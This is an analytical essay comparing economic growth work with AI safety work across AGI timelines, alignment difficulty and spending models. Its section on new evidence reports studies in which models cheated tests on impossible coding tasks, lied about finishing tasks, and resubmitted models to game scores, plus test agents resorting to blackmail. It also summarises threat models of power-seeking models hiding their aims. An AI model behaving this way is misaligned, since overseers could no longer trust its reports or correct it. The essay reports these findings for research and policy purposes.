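Leigh cites calculations by Chad Jones that can justify spending 1% of GDP a year on reducing AI risk, even if future generations are given no weight. In Jones's main case, the justified spending is over 8%. Ord estimated that the world spent about $100 million specifically on existential risk in 2020, roughly a millionth of its output. Trammell and Aschenbrenner think this greatly understates the effort, because it leaves out the cost of regulation and work that people do for other reasons. Even a hundred times Ord's estimate would be far below 1% of world output.

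Growiec and Prettner add that the Kuznets curve fails if countries cannot coordinate, or if an AI system's values become fixed before people recognise the danger. The second possibility is especially serious for AGI, because a society that pollutes its rivers can clean them up once it is richer, but it may have no chance to correct a misaligned AGI.

Money can also affect how companies race to build AGI. *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models firms that choose between speed and safety. In the model, giving each firm more resources always brings AGI forward, but the effect on the chance of catastrophe once AGI arrives depends on the size of the market. This effect reverses above a critical size, where firms race even though they expect AGI to do them more harm than good. An economic boom could therefore make AGI either safer or more dangerous,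 depending on the structure of the industry.

### Short and long timelines

The growth model describes risk over centuries. In the simulation, the total risk over the next 20 years is only about 2.5%, and less than a tenth of all future risk comes before the hazard rate peaks. After the peak, the hazard rate eventually declines by 0.4% a year, which halves it in about 170 years. Most of the benefit of faster growth comes from shortening that long decline.

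If AGI arrives within 20 years and has a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe, extra wealth would have little time to reduce the risk. With the simulation's numbers, an extra percentage point of growth for 20 years would lower the hazard by only about 4%, even if the world already spent the right amount on safety.

Extra time could do much more. Suppose each additional year of safety work removes a tenth of the remaining AI risk, as in one of Bostrom's cases. Delaying AGI by a year then cuts a 10% risk by one percentage point, while another year of exposure to other dangers adds about 0.1 points of risk. The delay would be worthwhile even if safety work were only a fifth as productive, but not if people waste the year or a more careless developer uses it to catch up. Clancy likewise thinks that if transformative AI could be near, several years of favouring protective technologies over dangerous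 ones could be quite valuable.

If AGI is a century away, the growth model is much more relevant. The extra wealth from faster growth could then fund decades of safety work, and the world would have good defences against nuclear war and engineered viruses sooner. The transition to AGI would still be dangerous, but a society several times richer might be willing to give up far more to make it safe.

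Aligned AGI could bring the benefits of wealth much sooner. The long-run formula implies that a well-run society would cut its hazard by about 40% in a decade of 30% annual growth, an improvement that would take over a century at 2%. But this works only if people are still in charge of safety policy, and earlier housing or permitting reform would contribute very little to the boom.

### How much growth policy speeds up AI

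Any harm that general growth work does through AI depends on how much sooner it makes AGI arrive. Suppose reforms make the economy 5% larger than it would have been, which takes five years of an extra percentage point of growth. Suppose also that AI spending rises by 5% as a result, and that AGI arrives when yearly spending reaches a certain level. The time gained depends on how fast AI spending is already growing:

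| Yearly growth of AI spending | AGI arrives sooner by |
|---|---|
| 100% | 26 days |
| 50% | 6 weeks |
| 20% | 3 months |
| 5% | 1 year |

If AGI is close, AI spending is probably growing fast anyway, so general growth policy would have the least effect on AGI's arrival date in the scenario that worries people most. One person who replied to Yudkowsky pointed out that the investor Peter Thiel regards computing as the exception to the general slowdown in technology. If computers improved quickly while the rest of the economy stagnated, a modest recovery elsewhere might not make much difference to AI.

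If each year of safety work removes a tenth of a 10% risk, losing six weeks of that work would add about 0.13 percentage points. Being 5% richer would lower the risk by about 1%, or 0.1 points, in a society that already chose its safety policy well. These effects roughly cancel, and both estimates rest on guesses, so nobody can say with confidence whether general growth work makes AI slightly more or slightly less dangerous. Effects this small are little reason for safety researchers to oppose housing reform or for growth advocates to present it as AI safety.

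Some reforms affect AI directly, so the amount they add to the economy is the wrong measure of their effect on AI timelines. If companies are short of electricity, a permitting law that opens large data centres six months sooner could bring AGI forward by more than all the growth in the example. Visas for engineers could also have a larger effect than that growth, though some of the people who receive them may work on safety. Growth in the poorest countries has very little effect on AI, since they do very little of the world's research. Housing reform is probably closer to that case, because it makes people richer without adding much to dangerous technology.

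## How likely each timeline is, and where effort counts most

A century without AGI is the case that most favours growth work, and the estimates Whitaker cited in 2021 put its probability anywhere from 20% to 80%. Most forecasters now expect AGI well before 2100, but disagree about whether it will take a few years or a few decades.

### What forecasters expect now

*Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, a Forecasting Research Institute survey from April and May 2026, gives the slowest of the main recent forecasts. It defines AGI as a commercial system that beats a 90th-percentile professional on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation, at no more than five times the cost of human labour. The median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel will agree such a system exists before 2100. If that happens, the median date is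 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039 and 75% by 2065. Superforecasters gave the same 80% and a median of 2047.

The 2050 date is easy to misread, because it applies only to futures where AGI arrives this century. Multiplying by 80% gives a 20% chance by 2039, 40% by 2050 and 60% by 2065, so the overall median is in the late 2050s. (This mixes medians from two questions, so it is only approximate.)

In his March 2026 essay *Broad Timelines*, Ord forecasts when transformative AI will arrive. He loosely defines it as AI that could take over the world if misaligned and that doubles the rate of scientific and technological progress. His median is 2038, and his 80% interval runs from 3 to 100 years, which leaves a 10% chance that it takes more than a century. He thinks everyone should have a distribution about this broad, because well-informed people disagree too much for anyone to be sure of a narrow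 range. Daniel Kokotajlo, a co-author of the *AI 2027* scenario and a leading advocate of short timelines, also had a broad distribution. At the time, his median for AI that matches top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks was 2030, with a 10% chance that it would take more than 25 years.

Kokotajlo's group, the AI Futures Project, has since moved to much earlier dates. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) give a 35% to 65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work arrives before 2028. They also think a superhuman AI researcher will probably arrive in 2027, meaning that a company would rather rely on AI alone than on the world's best human researchers without AI. Both forecasts assume that nobody deliberately slows AI down much, so the real chances are lower. They published within a week of the evidence that changed their minds, and warned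 that their modelling might contain errors.

These forecasts change quickly. *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*, from April, brought Kokotajlo's median for an automated coder forward from late 2029 to mid-2028. In August the AI Futures Project reported that its timelines had hardly changed, but three months later they changed a lot. A graph from 80,000 Hours, which Ord reproduces, shows that the average forecast of the time until AGI on the forecasting site Metaculus fell from about 50 years to about 5 over a five-year period. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind said in December 2025 that AGI could be five to ten years away, and now says two to three, according to Tom's Guide's *Google's AI chief says human-level AI could arrive by 2028*. He admits that he chose some of his urgent language to make governments pay attention, so his public dates may not be pure forecasts.

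The table converts three of these distributions into probabilities for periods counted from late 2026. Most entries are interpolated between published figures and rounded to the nearest five percentage points.

| Forecast | Within 10 years | 10 to 30 years | 30 to 100 years | Later or never |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forecasting Research Institute, median expert | 15% | 35% | 30% or more | 20% or less |
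| Ord | 45% | 25% | 20% | 10% |
| Kokotajlo, early 2026 | 75% | 15% | 10%, including later dates | – |

The definitions differ, so the rows are not strictly comparable. But an equal mix of the three forecasts is very close to Ord's own row, so his numbers are a reasonable summary of informed opinion. All three forecasts predate the evidence that led the AI Futures Project to change its forecast in November, so the first column is probably a little low.

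### Measured progress, and why experts read it differently

That evidence was METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR, a nonprofit that measures AI capabilities, spent 11 weeks examining internal data at Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, METR found that scores on Anthropic's index of benchmarks had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8). METR is confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause. It guesses that about 80% of the current acceleration comes from using AI in the research.

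If AI speeds up AI research, the better AI that results could speed it up further. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, writes that a naive extrapolation implies superintelligence within a year if the acceleration compounds. Her employer, METR, is more cautious in its report. It notes that the index covers tasks that are easy to check, so it may exaggerate real progress, and that progress from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually slow (Infobae, *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA*, 2026). METR saw no major obstacle to another year of progress but had little confidence in this conclusion.

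Outsiders cannot check much of this. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. The acceleration is also hard to see without Anthropic's unreleased models. TheZvi concedes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that someone who looks only at public models could argue that progress jumped once and the pace otherwise didn't change.

People with shorter timelines have better recent forecasting records. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, scored 18 months of predictions and found that superforecasters underestimated progress the most and AI experts by less, while company leaders were slightly too optimistic. For example, in a Forecasting Research Institute survey, the median expert predicted that by the end of 2026 AI would complete, with 80% reliability, software tasks that take a skilled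 person 3.4 hours. Before the survey closed, METR reported a model at 3.1 hours, up from a best of 1.5 hours when the survey opened.

But Todd adds that most forecasters correctly expected AI to have little effect on GDP and employment by now. These economic forecasts matter more for growth work than the forecasts of test scores, which were wrong over the same period.

A podcast from about early 2025 with Erdil and Barnett, both then at Epoch AI, shows the economic side of this disagreement. Erdil expected it to take about 30 years to build AI that could do any remote job, although AI's progress in mathematics impressed him. He argued that mathematicians are a tiny part of the economy, and that automating them would leave hundreds of other bottlenecks. He thought ordinary work depends more on adapting plans and acting sensibly over long periods, which AI had learned much more slowly than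 mathematics. He also argued that if nearly everyone does something well, evolution has probably refined the skill over a long time, so it will be hard to reproduce in a machine. Erdil has since shortened his timeline, and Ord gives Erdil's median for the full automation of remote work as 2045.

Ord doubts that the growing length of tasks AI can complete is a very good measure of its usefulness. In an analysis of METR's data from December 2025, he found that OpenAI's o3 model cost about $350 an hour for tasks at the limit of its ability, compared with about $120 for a human engineer, and it failed at half of them. He suspected that the costs for OpenAI's models were overestimates. Reliability is also uncertain. Two curves fit METR's results about equally well, but their estimates of the length of tasks that AI can complete 99% of the time differ by a factor of 20. People who accept the same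 measurements can therefore disagree by years about when a company could replace its staff with AI.

### The chance of no AGI this century

The median expert on the institute's panel gives a 20% chance to a century without AGI. Part of that 20% covers futures in which the technology exists but the panel does not agree that it counts as AGI. Ord's distribution puts roughly 15% on dates after 2100, and Kokotajlo's puts a few per cent at most. A probability between 10% and 20% seems reasonable, compared with about 80% on Davidson's central estimate.

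The change is much smaller when compared with the surveys that Whitaker cited, which left 20% to 30%. By that comparison, what has changed since 2021 is mostly the timing. Far more of the probability now falls in the next 30 years, when growth work would have time to produce less than a tenth of the gains it would produce over a century.

One survey still makes slow timelines look much more likely. In December 2024 the research group AI Impacts asked AI researchers when machines would do every task better and more cheaply than people, and they gave a 50% chance of this by 2042, according to Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026). When asked when every occupation could be automated, they gave a 50% chance by 2098. AI Impacts cannot fully explain the 56-year gap, though differences in wording probably account for part of it.

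The choice between those dates matters a lot to a growth advocate, because a permanently higher growth rate produces about 3% of a century's gain in 16 years and about half in 72 years. But the same researchers did not expect AI to solve a famous open problem in mathematics until about 2054. Todd reports that it appears to have solved one in September 2026, although the proof still awaits formal validation, so their later date for occupations also deserves some scepticism.

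AGI could also arrive without ending ordinary growth. The institute's definition covers only non-physical work, so an economy could have AGI and still need people to build its houses and power lines. Barnett, the more optimistic of the two Epoch researchers, was only 70% to 80% sure that AI as good as humans at everything would bring growth above 30% a year. A growth advocate can therefore put the chance that ordinary growth continues this century somewhat above the 10% to 20% chance that AGI doesn't arrive.

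### Reasons to concentrate on short timelines

The best timeline to plan for depends on how likely each one is and on its leverage, meaning how much a person's work would achieve if that timeline turned out to be right. Someone might think AGI is more likely in 2040 than in 2028 and still plan for 2028, because their work would do more good if AGI came that early.

Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, argued in a reply to *Broad Timelines* that most people should concentrate on the early dates, though he agrees with Ord that uncertainty is wide. He gives a 25% chance that AI research is fully automated within two and a half years and a 50% chance within five. He argues that because few people are working on the problem now, each of them makes more difference. It is also clearer whom to influence and which technical methods to work on, because the companies, methods and politicians involved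 are probably the ones we already know. Finally, he thinks short timelines are more dangerous, so safety work can reduce risk by more.

Greenblatt adds that work aimed at an early AGI usually stays useful if AGI comes later, whereas work aimed at a later AGI helps less if AGI comes early. This seems right for research on today's models but less convincing for political campaigns. People who warn that AGI will arrive by 2028 could be discredited if it doesn't, a risk that worries Ord.

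### MacAskill and Taylor's reply

The most careful argument against favouring short timelines is Forethought's *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* (2026), a research note by the philosopher William MacAskill and Mia Taylor. They compare worlds where AI research becomes fully automated by the end of 2027, 2035 or 2045, and distinguish two ways to do good:

- takeover impact = reduction in the risk of AI takeover × value of the future if AI does not take over
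- trajectory impact = improvement in that future × chance that AI does not take over

Preventing an AI takeover is worth less if the future is likely to go badly for some other reason, such as a coup. Arguments for prioritising short timelines are usually based only on how much risk people can remove.

MacAskill and Taylor each estimated how likely a future without AI takeover is to be close to the best possible. They multiplied the chances that no group of fewer than 20 people ends up controlling almost everything, that no other catastrophe occurs, that enough people with good values hold power, and that society neither locks in mistakes nor fails to bargain over its differences.

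| AI research fully automated by the end of | Taylor | MacAskill |
|---|---|---|
| 2027 | 0.21 | 0.044 |
| 2035 | 0.27 | 0.068 |
| 2045 | 0.14 | 0.043 |

(Taylor's factors for 2045 actually multiply to 0.16.) MacAskill is far more pessimistic about whether people with good enough values will be in power, but both rate 2035 highest. For the 2027 timeline, they worry most that a small group will seize control during a very fast transition. They think China is much more likely to lead in AI by 2045, and they expect extreme concentration of power to be more likely if it does.

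On these estimates, the future is 30% to 50% more valuable in the 2035 world than in the 2027 world. Someone who could cut takeover risk by one percentage point in the 2035 world should therefore focus on the 2027 world only if they could cut the risk there by about 1.3 to 1.5 points. MacAskill and Taylor think that experienced researchers and policymakers who can start immediately may well meet that test. Funders probably do not, because new organisations take time to build and money is hard to spend well quickly.

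Longer timelines also give a movement time to grow. By the note's estimate, the effective altruism community has historically grown by 10% to 25% a year. Eight more years at that pace would multiply its resources by two to six. Governments would also have more time to act, which lowers the risk but leaves less for any one group to contribute.

For trajectory impact, they tentatively favour timelines of ten years or more. Humanity is more likely to avoid a takeover if it has longer to prepare, so there is more likely to be a future that preventing coups or improving public debate could make better. If AGI is far away, longtermists can therefore work on improving what happens after it as well as on existential risk, and anyone who uses long timelines to argue for growth work must compare it with both.

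MacAskill and Taylor put little trust in their own numbers, and write that they could easily have ranked the 2027 world first if they had made the estimates on a different day. Their ratios are also small compared with the disagreement about when AGI will arrive. Kokotajlo gives AGI within ten years about five times the probability that the institute's median expert does, and the difference between 0.21 and 0.27 is too small to offset that. The note is most useful for showing what a case for short timelines has to include.

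### Work that takes years to pay off

Ord thinks people who worry about AI may be neglecting projects that need five years or more. New research fields, movements, books and careers take years to have much effect, but that effect can become very large. In 2009, he and MacAskill launched Giving What We Can, which encourages people to give to effective charities. After 17 years it had more than 10,000 members, and Ord estimates that together they have had thousands of times the impact he would have had alone.

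Ord applies the same reasoning to writing a book, which takes about five years to have a real impact. He gives transformative AI a 1 in 5 chance of arriving within that time, so the book keeps 80% of its expected value. If someone's best option takes five to ten years to produce results, he guesses that it will still be their best option about half the time once they allow for AI timelines. The AI Futures Project's November forecast puts the chance that AI can do all white-collar work before 2028 at 35% to 65%, with some further chance in the following years. On that forecast, a book begun now would keep less than 65% of its expected value, and perhaps less than 35%.

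Delaney's *What timelines to act on* collects the arguments for planning around short timelines and around long ones. Besides the points about neglect and clear targets, he notes that people who plan for short timelines can change course if AGI fails to arrive. The arguments for planning around long timelines are that many people in AI safety are young and will have more influence later, some international agreements need many steps in sequence, and a later American government may be more willing to regulate AI.

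Two of his considerations depend on how dangerous AGI is. If catastrophe is unlikely overall, most of the danger may come from unusually early AGI, so safety work should focus on that case. If catastrophe is very likely, the few good outcomes may mostly involve late AGI, so it makes more sense to prepare for that.

Delaney finds the reasons to favour short timelines slightly stronger than the reasons to favour long ones, and suggests planning for the 30th percentile of one's distribution over AGI arrival dates. On Ord's numbers that is around 2033, five years before his median. This is only a rule of thumb, and Delaney agrees that in principle people should add up the effects of their work across every timeline. He also thinks people should specialise, with staff at AI companies concentrating on very early dates and school pupils on later ones.

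### Multiplying probability by leverage

*Timelines to what?*, a Substack post, shows how leverage can reverse a ranking. It starts with a rough estimate, which Greenblatt endorsed in conversation, of how the decisions that matter most for AI's effects are spread over time. This is a better guide for a career than the date of AGI, since some of those decisions will come before AGI and others after it. The post then gives the years before 2029 three times the normal leverage and the years after 2036 a third of it. Multiplying the estimate for each period by its leverage and rescaling the results to total 100% gives the last column.

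| Period | Share of important decisions | Leverage | Product | Share after weighting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before 2029 | 15% | 3 | 45 | 44% |
| 2029–2032 | 25% | 1 | 25 | 24% |
| 2033–2036 | 20% | 1 | 20 | 19% |
| After 2036 | 40% | 1/3 | 13 | 13% |

After weighting, the years before 2029 rank first instead of last, and the years after 2036 rank last instead of first. Suppose a master's degree would take up 2027 and 2028, make someone 40% more effective until 2036, and have no effect after that. Before weighting, they would have 1.4 × (25 + 20) = 63 units of impact by 2036 with the degree, and 15 + 25 + 20 = 60 without it. After weighting, the score is about 60 with the degree and 87 without it, so it is better to start work immediately.

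The post says that its leverage figures, which it adapts from a 2024 survey on a slightly different question, may be completely wrong. The reversal is fairly sensitive to them. If the later years keep a leverage of 1, the early years still lead by 45 to 40. If the early years' leverage is also 2 instead of 3, the early years trail by 30 to 40.

Growth work, unlike existential-risk work, has more leverage the later AGI arrives. If advocates permanently raise the growth rate and the gains end when AGI arrives, the total gain grows with the square of the time available. The next table combines this rule with Ord's distribution, using a typical date for each period.

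| AGI arrives | Probability | Share of a century's gain achieved | Product | Share of growth work's expected value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Within 10 years (say 5) | 45% | 0.25% | 0.1% | 1% |
| In 10 to 30 years (say 20) | 25% | 4% | 1% | 5% |
| In 30 to 100 years (say 60) | 20% | 36% | 7.2% | 39% |
| Later or never | 10% | 100% | 10% | 55% |

Growth work has about 18% of the value it would have if a century without AGI were certain, and more than half of that 18% comes from a scenario with a 10% chance. The Forecasting Research Institute's numbers give about 32%, and Kokotajlo's give between 4% and 11%. In 2021, Davidson's central estimate would have given roughly 80%.

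A growth advocate therefore has little reason to care whether AGI arrives in 2028 or 2033, though the difference matters enormously to a safety researcher. The case for growth work depends on the chance that AGI takes more than 30 years, and the recent measurements of AI progress are only indirect evidence about that.

Growth work loses less of its value if it produces a one-off rise in income, because the total benefit then grows only in proportion to time. On Ord's distribution, a reform that produces such a rise keeps about 29% of the value it would have over a full century, and more if the gain outlasts the arrival of AGI.

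## How alignment difficulty changes the value of safety work

The value of extra safety work depends on how hard alignment is as well as on when AGI arrives. Whitaker's scheme addresses whether alignment is likely, but a donor needs to know how much an extra dollar or hour would raise the chance of success. Extra work does little if alignment is sure to succeed or sure to fail.

### When extra work changes the outcome

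Suppose the chance of aligning AGI in time depends on how much safety work people do, W, and on how much work would give even odds, D:

chance of success = W / (W + D)

D stands for alignment difficulty. Nobody knows how success really depends on D and the amount of safety work, but the relationship assumed here is simple and behaves sensibly. Doing 10% more work raises the odds of success by 10%, which raises the probability of success, p, by about 0.1 × p × (1 − p).

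The table also shows the effect of another kind of risk work, which makes it one percentage point less likely that anyone builds AGI. Gains are in percentage points.

| D compared with W | Chance of success | Gain from 10% more safety work | Catastrophe avoided if AGI is 1 point less likely |
|---|---|---|---|
| A hundredth | 99% | 0.09 | 0.01 |
| A tenth | 91% | 0.8 | 0.09 |
| Equal | 50% | 2.4 | 0.5 |
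| 10 times | 9% | 0.8 | 0.91 |
| 100 times | 1% | 0.1 | 0.99 |

Extra safety work achieves about 25 times as much when alignment has an even chance of success as when success is nearly certain or nearly impossible. At a 91% chance of success, it still achieves a third of the maximum, so safety work remains valuable even when alignment is "likely". Whitaker's "unlikely" column covers chances ranging from even odds, where extra work is most valuable, to near zero, where it is almost useless.

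The value of extra work could peak much more sharply. If alignment needs a discovery that comes only after a certain amount of work, the chance of success might depend on the fourth powers of work (W) and difficulty (D). An extra 10% of work would then add 9 percentage points to the chance of success when the odds are even, but less than a hundredth of a point when the problem is ten times too hard.

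Two people can agree that alignment has a 50% chance of success and still disagree about how much more safety work would help. One thinks the problem is finely balanced, so 10% more work raises the chance of success by 2.4 percentage points. The other thinks the problem is either trivial or hopeless, with a 99% or 1% chance of success, so the same work adds about 0.1 points.

### If alignment is nearly impossible

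In the table's bottom row, making AGI one percentage point less likely prevents about ten times as much catastrophe as doing 10% more research. The existential-risk work that matters there is delaying or restraining AGI, through treaties, regulation and campaigns to stop companies building it. However, reducing the likelihood of AGI by one point may cost far more than 10% more research. In the top row, restraint prevents almost no harm and holds back the benefits of aligned AGI.

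Anthropic's *Core views on AI safety* (2023) reaches much the same conclusion by dividing the possibilities into three scenarios:

- Optimistic: existing methods, such as training models on human feedback, are already largely sufficient.
- Intermediate: catastrophe is a real possibility, but a substantial scientific and engineering effort can prevent it.
- Pessimistic: people cannot control a system far more capable than themselves, so they must not build one.

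Anthropic expects safety research to have the most impact if alignment is moderately difficult. In a pessimistic scenario, Anthropic would gather evidence that safety methods do not work and raise the alarm, so that the world's institutions could prevent the development of dangerous AI. In a slightly less pessimistic scenario, it might support halting AI progress while safety research continued. A company that makes its money from AI has an incentive not to conclude that nobody should build it, so outsiders would need to be able to check its evidence.

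Sammy Martin argues in *Ten Levels of AI Alignment Difficulty* (2023) that technical research can even do harm if alignment is very hard. A method too weak for AGI can still make today's models look safe and sell better, which speeds up AI development and hides the problem. But he doesn't think this justifies dismissing simpler kinds of safety research, because nobody knows which methods are too weak.

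Growth advocates also have a reason to support restraint in AGI development. If restraint worked, it would turn a short timeline into a long one, giving the benefits of growth work time to compound.

### Where people place the problem

Martin's scale builds on one by Chris Olah, a co-founder of Anthropic. Olah compares alignment to projects of increasing difficulty: building a steam engine, carrying out the Apollo programme, and settling whether P equals NP, an open problem in mathematics. Martin instead asks which methods would be enough to align transformative AI.

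| Level | What would be enough |
|---|---|
| 1 | Ordinary training, without reckless goals |
| 2–3 | Feedback from people, or from an AI that imitates human feedback |
| 4–5 | AI help in supervising work that people cannot judge alone, and in finding better ways to supervise |
| 6 | Supervision that also examines a model's internal workings |
| 7 | Experiments on dangerous systems that people can still contain |
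| 8 | A theory, worked out beforehand, of how models carry what they learn into new situations |
| 9 | A replacement for today's deep learning |
| 10 | Nothing |

In 2023 he put the methods that companies applied to their best models between levels 2 and 3. If those methods are enough, he thinks more resources should go to misuse, economic disruption and geopolitics. *How difficult is AI Alignment?*, a revision of the scale, adds that alignment research and capability research diverge more at higher levels. Customers want models that do as they ask, which gives companies a commercial reason to pay for work at the lower levels, so a donor's money probably adds more at the higher levels.

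Evan Hubinger, who leads a team at Anthropic that stress-tests its alignment work, considers most current language models pretty well aligned. In *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* (2025), he argues that alignment could still easily be as hard as the Apollo programme. If it only required training away bad behaviour that people can detect, he would rate it about as hard as building the steam engine and expect it to succeed. He is somewhat sceptical that it is as hard as solving P versus NP.

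Jan Leike, also at Anthropic, is more hopeful. He wrote in *Alignment is not solved* (January 2026) that he had never been so optimistic, though he accepts that aligning superintelligence might be extremely difficult. He wants people to build an AI that matches them at alignment research and that they trust more than themselves to do it well. He argues that if humans could eventually have solved the problem, that AI can too, a view close to level 5.

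Nate Soares is one of the field's best-known pessimists, and Martin associates his views with level 8. But in *A central AI alignment problem*, Soares says he does not think alignment is extraordinarily difficult on a purely technical level. Much of his pessimism comes from seeing almost nobody work on the problems he considers central. In the formula, he worries more that W is small than that D is enormous. Someone who agrees with him has a strong reason to fund research on those neglected problems, and little reason to fund more of what companies already do.

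### New evidence on difficulty

In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) provide the best recent evidence that alignment is getting easier. They asked automated researchers running on Claude Opus 4.8 to correct ten known faults in small open models, including deception, flattery and obedience to harmful requests. Five automated researchers worked on each fault for up to 48 hours, proposing training methods, testing them and sharing the results. For all ten faults, the top-scoring method also improved the model's behaviour on a test the automated researchers had never seen.

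Chen and colleagues also paid 28 people with experience in AI safety to spend up to eight hours devising a method. For all seven faults these people tackled, the AI researchers found a better method, taking 6.4 hours on average. The comparison favours the AI researchers, because the people could not test and revise their ideas, and the AI's score was the best of about 150 attempts. Giving the AI researchers a human idea to start from made no difference.

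In another trial, Claude Sonnet 5 prepared training data for an early version of Claude Opus 4.8, a slightly more capable model. After about 60 hours and some 50 attempts, Sonnet 5 had produced only 2,400 examples, which brought the model's score on an automated behaviour audit to 65%. The released version, which went through Anthropic's full alignment training, scored 72%. This result matters for Leike's plan, which relies on each generation of AI helping to align the next.

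In that study, an AI researcher cost about $4 an hour, compared with $150 for a human. If these results hold up, companies can soon buy huge amounts of this kind of research cheaply, and a donor who pays people to do it will add very little. Human safety work would then be valuable mostly for problems that nobody can yet measure.

*Automated alignment is harder than you think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026), from the UK's AI Security Institute, argues that automated research could convince people that a dangerous system is safe, even if the AIs doing the research aren't trying to deceive anyone. Somebody has to judge how far results from one model apply to a more powerful one, and human judgement on such questions is unreliable. An AI trained on human approval will also tend to make the mistakes that reviewers miss.

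Copies of one model are also likely to make the same mistakes. Suppose ten safety checks each have a 10% chance of missing a serious fault. The chance that all ten miss it is one in 10 billion if the checks are independent, but still 10% if they all miss the same faults. In most sciences, later results expose such errors, but in alignment, researchers might discover the error only after a company has deployed a misaligned system.

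Current models sometimes mislead the people they work for. According to Bowkis and colleagues, Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat the tests 45% of the time on impossible coding tasks, and GPT-5.5 lied about having finished such a task in 29% of samples. The rate was much lower in the experiment on correcting faults, where Chen and colleagues found cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts, or 2.4%. In 26 of these, the AI resubmitted the same model to try to get a higher score by chance. Chen and colleagues caution that the AIs doing the research were not trying hard to avoid detection.

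Leike's account of Anthropic's work shows the same split between what people can measure and what they can't. In tests, Anthropic's AI agents had shown a serious kind of misbehaviour that included blackmail. After some fairly simple changes to training, it fell to almost zero with Claude Sonnet 4.5 in September 2025 and remained near zero in January 2026. But Anthropic also spent much of 2025 trying to supervise tasks with no clear right answer, and Leike reports little progress.

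Developers also rate the danger from their own models. Two teams reviewed a pilot risk report that Anthropic produced in 2025. Both accepted its estimate of the risk but doubted some of the arguments and evidence for it, and the exercise led Anthropic to substantially revise its account of the threats. Such a rating is some evidence that a particular model is safe to use, but much weaker evidence about how hard the next one will be to align.

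### What current models can show about AGI

Good behaviour from today's models is weaker evidence of easy alignment than it seems, because they would likely behave well in many scenarios where alignment is hard too. Anthropic warned in 2023 that the most pessimistic scenarios might look like optimistic ones until someone builds very powerful AI.

Suppose someone thinks alignment is equally likely to be easy or hard. They also think today's models had a 90% chance of behaving well if alignment is easy, and a 60% chance if it is hard. Seeing good behaviour should raise their confidence that alignment is easy from 50% to only 60%. Bad behaviour would have lowered it to 20%.

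People can still read and check most of what current models do. Hubinger thinks the hard part begins when they no longer can. In early 2024 he gave three ways in which a model might learn the wrong goals, each with his chance that it would be catastrophic:

- Learning to predict text could by itself produce a misaligned agent (5% to 10%).
- Later training could bring out a misaligned character (10% to 15%).
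- Training on long projects in the real world, such as running a company, could reward a model for seeking power and hiding its aims (20% to 25%).

By November 2025 Hubinger had lowered the first figure to between 1% and 5%, because much larger models had not developed that problem. This is progress, and it counts against the claim that today's models can teach us nothing about AGI. The misaligned characters that companies had seen were all easy to catch, but he thought companies had hardly begun training models on long projects, which worried him most.

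Researchers can study some of these dangers early by making a model misaligned on purpose. Transformer's *No, alignment isn't solved* compares this to biologists' use of fruit flies. Because researchers know what is wrong with the model, they can tell whether a fix works. They still have to guess whether it would work on a system that is better at hiding its faults.

### How much spending is justified

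Chad Jones's *The A.I. Dilemma* asked how much risk to accept in return for growth. His later paper, *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* (2025), assumes that somebody will build advanced AI and asks how much to spend on making it safer. Leigh's figure of over 8% of GDP comes from this later paper.

Jones's model needs an estimate of the risk, of what money can do about it and of how much people value their lives. In the main case:

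- AI has a 1% chance of killing everyone, once, in ten years' time.
- No amount of money can remove more than half of that risk.
- Spending a whole year's GDP would remove half of the removable part.
- An average American's remaining life is worth $10 million, or about 180 years of consumption.

The risk that remains after spending a share s of GDP every year for T years is

risk = fixed part + removable part × (1 − ξ)^(s × T)

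where ξ is the fraction of the removable part that one year's GDP would eliminate. Society should keep spending until another dollar of safety is worth no more than another dollar of consumption.

In Jones's main case, optimal spending to reduce the risk is 15.8% of GDP a year. It falls to 8.3% if the risk is 0.5%, and to 5.9% if money can remove only a fifth of the risk. He also ran the model 10 million times with different inputs, including risks of up to 2%. Optimal spending averaged 8.1% of GDP across these runs. It was at least 1% in 65% of them and zero in 33%.

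None of these figures counts future generations. They rest on the high value people already place on their own lives. American government agencies value a life at about $10 million in ordinary safety policy, so avoiding a 1% risk of death is worth $100,000 to each person, more than the country's yearly GDP per head of about $85,000. Jones also points out that the United States gave up nearly 4% of GDP during the Covid-19 pandemic, which had a death rate of around 0.3%. Shulman and Thornley's *Longtermism's Limited Role* uses standard cost-benefit analysis to make a similar case for far more government spending on catastrophic risks of every kind. Giving future people even modest weight raises Jones's main figure to 29.5%.

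But the March 2025 version of the model appears to have a mistake that makes these numbers too high. In the main case, spending a whole year's GDP cuts risk by a quarter of a percentage point. At $10 million per life, that is worth $25,000 to each person and costs them $85,000. Even the first dollars, which are somewhat more effective, return less than they cost, so the right amount to spend is zero. The mistake seems to come from comparing ten years of spending with a value of life counted in single years, which makes life look ten times too valuable.

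With consistent units, a 10% risk, not a 1% risk, justifies spending 15.8% of GDP. A 5% risk justifies about 8%, and a risk below about 2.4% justifies no spending unless future generations count. No spending would then be justified in most of Jones's simulated cases. In the abstract of the published chapter, Jones repeats his conclusion that spending at least 1% of GDP a year is justified in most of the cases he considers.

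The case for large spending still holds for anyone who thinks the risk is much higher than 1%, as many experts do. Jones cites a survey of more than 2,500 AI researchers whose median estimate was 5% or 10%, depending on the question's wording. At those levels of risk, his argument holds even if we don't count future generations, though it is no longer one that nearly everyone should accept.

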